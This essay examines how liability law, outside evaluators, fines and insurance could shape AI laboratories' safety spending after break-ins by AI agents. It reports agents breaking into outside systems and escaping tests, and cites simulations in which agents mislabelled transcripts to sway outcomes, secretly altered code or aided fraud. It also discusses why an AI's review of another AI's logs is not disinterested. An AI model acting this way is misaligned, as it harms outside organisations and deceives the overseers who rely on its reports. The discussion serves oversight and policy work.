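Developers already use AI to search those records. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models in July 2026, AI agents searched roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for an outside reader therefore led Anthropic to improve its records before METR drew any conclusions from them.

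Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which was more than any human team could have read. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though less so because Claude was looking for misconduct by other versions of Claude.

Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in this search. But in simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents from leading developers sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Other agents in their experiments secretly changed code or helped a user commit fraud. These case studies used invented situations, so they cannot show how often such things would happen in a real company, but they do show that a court should not treat an AI's report on an AI as disinterested.

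DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be its only approver and auditor. A developer could have another company's model check the logs, and have people read a random sample. It could also plant known violations among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer catches, which would give a court a detection rate instead of the developer's claim that the review was thorough. That rate would depend on how hard the planted cases were to spot, so someone outside the company should choose them. Two models might also miss the same things if their training was similar.

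### Pressure on staff who report problems

Employees can often tell that a compliance program exists only on paper before any auditor does, so their freedom to speak is important evidence about a company's organization. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust.

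The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but ABC News found that it gave no further detail about what the three had done.

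Nobody outside the company yet knows who is right. A company has good reasons to restrict some information, including details that would help hackers. But the facts an evaluator most needs are often sensitive too, so a broad confidentiality policy can give a company grounds to dismiss almost anyone who talks frankly to an evaluator. A court could test the company's explanation by checking how it treated other employees who broke the same policy without raising safety concerns.

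The letter also said that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI. If so, they damaged the company's organization even if all three dismissals were justified.

Whistleblower protection is the usual remedy, but SB 53 might not cover a case like this. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but not those who report to an outside evaluator. Legislators could add approved evaluators, but a company could still praise the purpose of a disclosure and punish the employee for how they made it. Retaliation would be harder to prove if the company quietly moved the employee to duller work than if it dismissed them.

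### Outside evaluators and their limits

Most of these remedies depend on an outsider who can see how the company works, so the terms of access matter a great deal. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes, mostly of wording. That speaks well of Anthropic, but when a company can veto reviews, readers who see only favourable ones cannot know how many unfavourable ones it stopped.

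Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team (Kanehiro Akinai, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. In METR's November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

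The critic SE Gyges thinks the arrangement is still close to worthless (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI laboratories and has acknowledged strong social ties between its staff and theirs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the work. METR's reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator, but its independence should not depend on the character of its staff.

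Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies gain less from hiring a friendly reviewer. She admits that this has limits. METR's report on the break-in described its methods but left out its prompts, and OpenAI had restricted the period and the subjects METR could examine. A company that controls the scope of an investigation can keep the worst facts out of it even if it allows full publication.

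The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should prevent large developers from going without an auditor, but developers will still have an interest in finding a lenient one. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot revoke its regulator's authority, whereas Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Legislators could come closer to the banking model by having a public body choose the evaluator and set its access, with the developer paying.

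## What the rules would do to a laboratory's spending on safety

A developer must set its safety budget before it knows whether anything will go wrong, so the law can influence that budget only through what the developer expects to pay later. Strict liability and a compliance defence can lead the same developer to take quite different precautions. Which rule is better depends largely on whether the developer could pay for the harm and how much of its safety work a court can see.

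### One laboratory under two rules

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI laboratory runs agents that have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, which would cost other people $10 billion. On average, the agents therefore do $200 million of harm a year.

The laboratory can reduce the risk with documented controls, such as a sandbox, automatic alerts and a written rule on who can stop a test. These cost $40 million a year and cut the risk to 1.2%. It can also do more thorough work that leaves little evidence for a court, for instance by giving engineers time to investigate unusual log entries. This costs $30 million more and cuts the risk to 0.8%.

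Assume that a liable company pays for the whole harm, that investigators always trace a disaster to its source, and that the laboratory wants the lowest average cost. Under strict liability, a laboratory that can afford to pay $10 billion compares three totals:

- with no precautions, it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages;
- with documented controls, it spends $40 million and expects $120 million in damages, or $160 million in total;
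- with the deeper effort as well, it spends $70 million and expects $80 million in damages, or $150 million in total.

It does both, which is also the cheapest outcome for society.

Under a compliance defence, the documented controls are enough to excuse the laboratory. They cost it $40 million, and the victims bear the remaining risk. The deeper effort would raise its costs to $70 million without improving its legal position, so it stops at the documented controls. A disaster is then 50% more likely than under strict liability.

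A court could require deeper safety effort if it could observe that effort. But *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), a study of how the law should make companies police their staff, notes that courts find human effort much harder to assess than equipment such as cameras and tape recorders. An AI laboratory probably depends more on human judgement than most companies do.

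The result also assumes that courts accept good controls as a defence. If the laboratory expected to lose more than three-quarters of its cases despite having good controls, the deeper effort would again be worth its cost. A defence that almost never succeeds therefore works much like strict liability, and Italian business groups say theirs almost never does.

### A laboratory that cannot pay

Now suppose the laboratory has only $3 billion in assets. It would pay no more for a $10 billion disaster than for a $3 billion one, so the threat of damages would not fully deter it. Economists call such a laboratory judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

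| Precautions | Strict liability, company can pay | Compliance defence, company can pay | Strict liability, $3 billion in assets | Compliance defence, $3 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Documented controls | $160 million | $40 million | $76 million | $40 million |
| Documented controls and deeper effort | $150 million | $70 million | $94 million | $70 million |

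The poorer laboratory takes no precautions under strict liability, because the documented controls cost $40 million and reduce its expected damages by only $24 million. It adopts the controls if the defence is available, because they then remove its liability entirely.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × harm. But a company whose assets are smaller than the harm can lose only its assets, so under strict liability it minimizes x + p(x) × assets. It therefore takes too little care, and if it is poor enough it takes none. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because a company that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability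 less likely.

In the example, strict liability leads a laboratory to adopt documented controls only if it has more than $5 billion in assets, and to make the deeper effort only if it has more than $7.5 billion. Under the compliance defence, a laboratory adopts documented controls if it has at least $2 billion.

A court could lose this advantage by setting the standard of care too high. The poorer laboratory would ignore any standard that cost more than $60 million a year to meet, since it would rather risk its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* also disputes Shavell's ranking, finding that a negligence rule can lead to less care than strict liability in more realistic versions of his model.

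A start-up that builds agents on another company's model probably could not pay $10 billion. No company could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from advanced AI, so for those disasters even the richest laboratory has the same incentives as a poorer one.

The defence also gives companies a reason to fake precautions. Suppose a safety program that exists only on paper costs $2 million and does nothing to reduce the risk. If the court accepts it, the laboratory pays nothing more. If the court rejects it, the laboratory is fully liable. For the richer laboratory, faking is cheaper than real controls if the court is fooled more than 81% of the time. For the poorer one, which has less to lose, the threshold is only 37%. Under strict liability a paper program would be worthless, because the court would not ask about precautions.

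### Why a fixed fine discourages monitoring

The $10 billion example assumed that investigators would always find the source of a disaster. Smaller incidents can stay hidden, and the evidence against a company may then come from its own monitoring. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Jennifer Arlen (1994) pointed out that strict liability can therefore punish a company for monitoring itself. She later developed the article with Reinier Kraakman.

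Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory's agents break into ten outside computer systems a year. The authorities find out about 20% of the break-ins and fine the laboratory $10 million for each, so it expects to pay $20 million a year. Monitoring would cost $5 million a year and prevent four of the ten break-ins, but the authorities would learn of 90% of the other six from its logs and alerts. Expected fines would rise to $54 million, and the laboratory's total cost, including monitoring, would rise from $20 million to $59 million.

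Raising the fine increases the laboratory's financial incentive not to monitor. At $20 million per break-in, the laboratory would pay $40 million if it did not monitor and $113 million if it did.

Both a negligence rule and Bant's theory can discourage a company from studying risks that a court may later say it knew about. One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, prefers no-fault liability for this reason. But Arlen's argument shows that no-fault liability can also discourage companies from collecting evidence, at least when harm is easy to hide.

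Lower fines for self-reported incidents can fix the problem. If the fine falls to $2 million for each reported break-in, the monitoring laboratory pays $10.8 million in fines and $5 million for monitoring. The total of $15.8 million is less than the $20 million it would pay without monitoring.

### Two fines instead of one

The discount could be too generous. If each break-in does $9 million of harm, a company that pays $2 million for it has little reason to prevent the next one. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a mixed regime, in which a company always pays something when its staff do harm but pays much more if it failed to monitor, investigate or report.

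Each fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. Monitoring makes that chance 90%, so a company that did its duty pays $10 million per detected break-in. Without monitoring the chance is 20%, so a company that neglected its duty pays $45 million. The laboratory now expects to pay $59 million if it monitors and $90 million if it doesn't. In each case, its expected cost equals the total expected harm plus any spending on monitoring, so the laboratory saves money by doing what is best for society.

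The higher fine must also make reporting a discovered break-in cheaper for the laboratory than hiding it. Reporting costs $10 million. If the authorities would find a concealed break-in only 20% of the time, hiding it costs $9 million on average, so the laboratory would hide it. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $50 million, or somewhat less if employees were likely to report the break-in themselves.

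Arlen and Kraakman favour combining strict liability with duty-based rules because each suits a different task. Strict liability is usually better at getting companies to make wrongdoing harder, since a company knows its own business and can choose the cheapest methods. Duty-based rules are better at getting companies to monitor and report. American sentencing guidelines already combine the two, but Arlen and Kraakman think the guidelines do not give companies the right incentives. Arlen also opposes a full compliance defence, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

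Two parts of their scheme would need adapting for AI. They assume that monitoring deters employees, who fear being caught. An AI agent has no career to lose, and as DeBardeleben notes, liability affects a model only through a company's choices about how to deploy it. Monitoring would therefore prevent harm only if the laboratory used it to stop dangerous runs and correct its models.

The scheme also requires someone to estimate how many incidents stay hidden, and nobody has good figures for AI agents. Some of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing, which suggests the number could be high. A legislator who overestimated the chance of detection would set both fines too low.

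### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants strict liability in tort for the most advanced AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

He argues that courts examine too few of a defendant's decisions in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court might examine how a laboratory tested a model without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

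Weil also doubts that following good practice is enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer can follow every accepted standard and still create an unacceptable risk, so it should sometimes wait until the methods improve. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to wait, and the developer usually knows the dangers better than any regulator.

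The worked example supports him on this point. Suppose the agents earn the richer laboratory $100 million a year before safety costs and damages. Under strict liability it would shut them down, because safety costs and damages would total at least $150 million. Under the defence it would spend $40 million on documented controls and keep a profit of $60 million, while the agents did an average of $120 million of harm to other people, for a net loss to society of $60 million a year.

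Porcaro (2026) made a similar proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, two weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a similar model bill, which would let victims sue the developers of the most advanced models without proving fault and would bar developers from using contracts to waive their liability.

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. For such risks he proposes punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller harms that could easily have been far worse. These punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

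This works only if near misses are common. Suppose a company can insure at most $1 billion. Punitive damages could then deter harms of up to $1 trillion if there were a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to $10 billion if there were ten. A court would also have to estimate how bad the catastrophe might have been. And a large penalty for each near miss would give laboratories another reason to hide them, so Weil's proposal would probably need something like Arlen and Kraakman's lower fine for companies that report.

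### Slabe's reply

Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal as a way of compensating victims. He would also accept strict liability for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. But he rejects strict liability for the serious criminal offence he proposes. He argues that a conviction would no longer carry the same condemnation if courts could convict a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right.

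He also worries about losing useful AI. Strict liability usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if companies do less of them. AI has far more uses, and a rule that convicts careful laboratories along with careless ones would discourage some of those uses.

This concern can apply to damages as well as convictions. Suppose the agents that earn the laboratory $100 million a year are worth another $80 million to users beyond what they pay. The agents are worth $180 million to society and cost $150 million, so society would be better off with them. But the laboratory would shut them down under strict liability, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. Weil expects liability to slow AI only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, but that is true only if users pay for most of the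 benefit they get.

The two proposals are compatible, since Weil writes about damages and Slabe about criminal convictions. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that a mixed regime could combine strict civil liability with a criminal penalty for companies that neglect their duties. Under that regime, the richer laboratory would take both precautions to reduce its damages, and would face prosecution if it lacked the documented ones.

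The combination works badly for the poorer laboratory, because a disaster would already cost it everything it had and a fine on top would make no difference. The laboratory would again compare $60 million with $76 million and take no precautions. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that when a company might be unable to pay, the government should inspect its monitoring regularly and punish failures before any harm occurs. In the example, penalties averaging just over $16 million a year for missing controls would change the laboratory's decision.

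Others also doubt that liability after the event is enough on its own. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls it "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

### Small fines and fast competitors

The worked example assumed that the penalty equals the harm. Most organizational fault laws cap penalties far lower, for example at about €1.55 million for Italy's new AI offence and 5 million francs in Switzerland. At a 2% risk of disaster, the Italian maximum adds about €31,000 a year to the laboratory's expected costs. A fine would have to exceed $2 billion to justify, on its own, spending $40 million a year on controls.

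The stigma of a conviction can cost a company more than the fine because, as Oxford Law Blogs (2021) argued, public companies care about their reputations. But people who use ChatGPT to write emails may keep using it even after its maker's agents attack another company. If the fines remain low, damages and bans will have to provide most of the deterrence.

Competition can also outweigh the legal incentive, because a laboratory whose precautions delay a product may lose customers to a faster rival. In the example, the richer laboratory would abandon all its precautions under strict liability once the delay cost it more than $50 million a year. Under the defence, it would keep the documented controls until the delay cost more than $160 million, because they reduce its liability so much. A compliance defence could therefore protect basic controls better when laboratories compete on speed, but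 it still gives the laboratory no reason to make the deeper effort.

Weil recognizes that races between developers distort their decisions. He adds that developers will do too little safety research even if they expect to pay for harm, because competitors benefit from the results without paying for the research. He suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research.

A developer may also be able to pass on the cost of liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses for a fee. Making the supplier liable can increase safety spending, but in one case the supplier charges higher fees and nobody invests more in safety. This is another reason to examine what each company in the chain could have done, instead of assuming that a developer will spend more on safety whenever it is held liable.

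Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, a concern Weil (2025) responds to in *The Case for AI Liability*. Some developers might also move abroad. Weil argues in his earlier article that foreign developers would still be liable to people they harmed in a country with strict rules, but he admits that victims might struggle to collect if the developer had few assets there.

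### Insurance

Insurance could make the poorer laboratory behave more like the richer one, but it has little reason to buy any. If it insured itself for $10 billion, 70% of the premium would go toward losses beyond its $3 billion in assets, and without insurance it would never have to pay for those losses. Shavell found that companies in this position tend to buy too little insurance or none.

The law could require laboratories to carry insurance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A laboratory would then pay for the risk to others through its yearly premium, and the insurer could compensate victims.

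How the rules affect precautions depends on what the insurer can see. Under strict liability, if the insurer could see everything, it would charge a fully careful laboratory $80 million, and the laboratory would take both precautions. If it could see only the documented controls, it would charge $120 million with or without the deeper effort, so the laboratory would stop at the controls. If it could see nothing, it would charge everyone the same premium, and the laboratory would take no precautions. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains the operators of a nuclear plant.

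Unlike a court, an insurer can send engineers to inspect a laboratory before anything goes wrong, but it may prefer to fight claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide what they learn from an incident so that nobody can use it to prove negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that no-fault rules leave less room for lawyers to argue a company out of liability, so insurers may have more reason to reduce the risk.

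Strict liability could make insurance more expensive for the public. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the rule would greatly increase duplicated coverage, in which two policies cover the same injury. If the added cost exceeded the gain in safety, the rule would hurt the people it was supposed to protect. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries that people already insure against, and weaker for a $10 billion disaster, which few victims could insure against fully.

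A legislator could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell objects that such a rule excludes too many companies. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but if accidents are rare, the average yearly harm may be only $100,000. A company that could easily pay that amount, and would take reasonable care, might still not have the required minimum.

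### Making executives personally liable

The examples treat the laboratory as one decision-maker, but executives make the choices and shareholders pay most of the damages. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, a chief executive who stays for three years has about a 94% chance of leaving before one happens. If her bonus depends on launching products quickly, she may skip precautions that would benefit the company in the long term.

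Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-term profits. According to Coffee (2022), corporate penalties deter managers least, although managers are best placed to monitor a company and change how it behaves. Buell's main reason for targeting managers, in *Criminally Bad Management* (2017), is that they have power over employees and that civil liability and pay arrangements have only a limited effect on how they use it.

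Personal liability can also work when a company has too little money for damages to deter it. The poorer laboratory saves $16 million a year by having no controls, but an executive who could go to prison for that decision would probably not think the saving was worth the risk. Shavell lists prison among the possible remedies when companies cannot pay, though he notes that it is costly for society.

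Fines on executives would probably do less. Arlen and Kraakman explain that when employees cause accidental harm, the company generally pays for their liability, through higher wages or by reimbursing them.

The main difficulty is proof. According to Oxford Law Blogs, senior executives generally escape serious legal threat as long as they do not order a crime, because prosecutors can seldom prove guilt from hints and coded language. An offence based on negligence avoids part of this problem. Under workplace manslaughter offences introduced in Australia, for example, officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

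Harsh penalties could also make executives too defensive. They might insist on controls that would look good in court and neglect deeper safety work, or avoid reading reports that would later be evidence of what they knew. Skilled people might refuse to take responsibility for the most dangerous work, leaving it to those who worry less about the consequences.

A narrower duty would reduce these risks. The law could require each laboratory to name an executive who must approve any test of a dangerous model with its safeguards off. That executive would commit an offence by approving a test without reviewing earlier incidents, or by restarting one after an escape without finding out how the agents got out. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the executive wanted a break-in, or that one followed.
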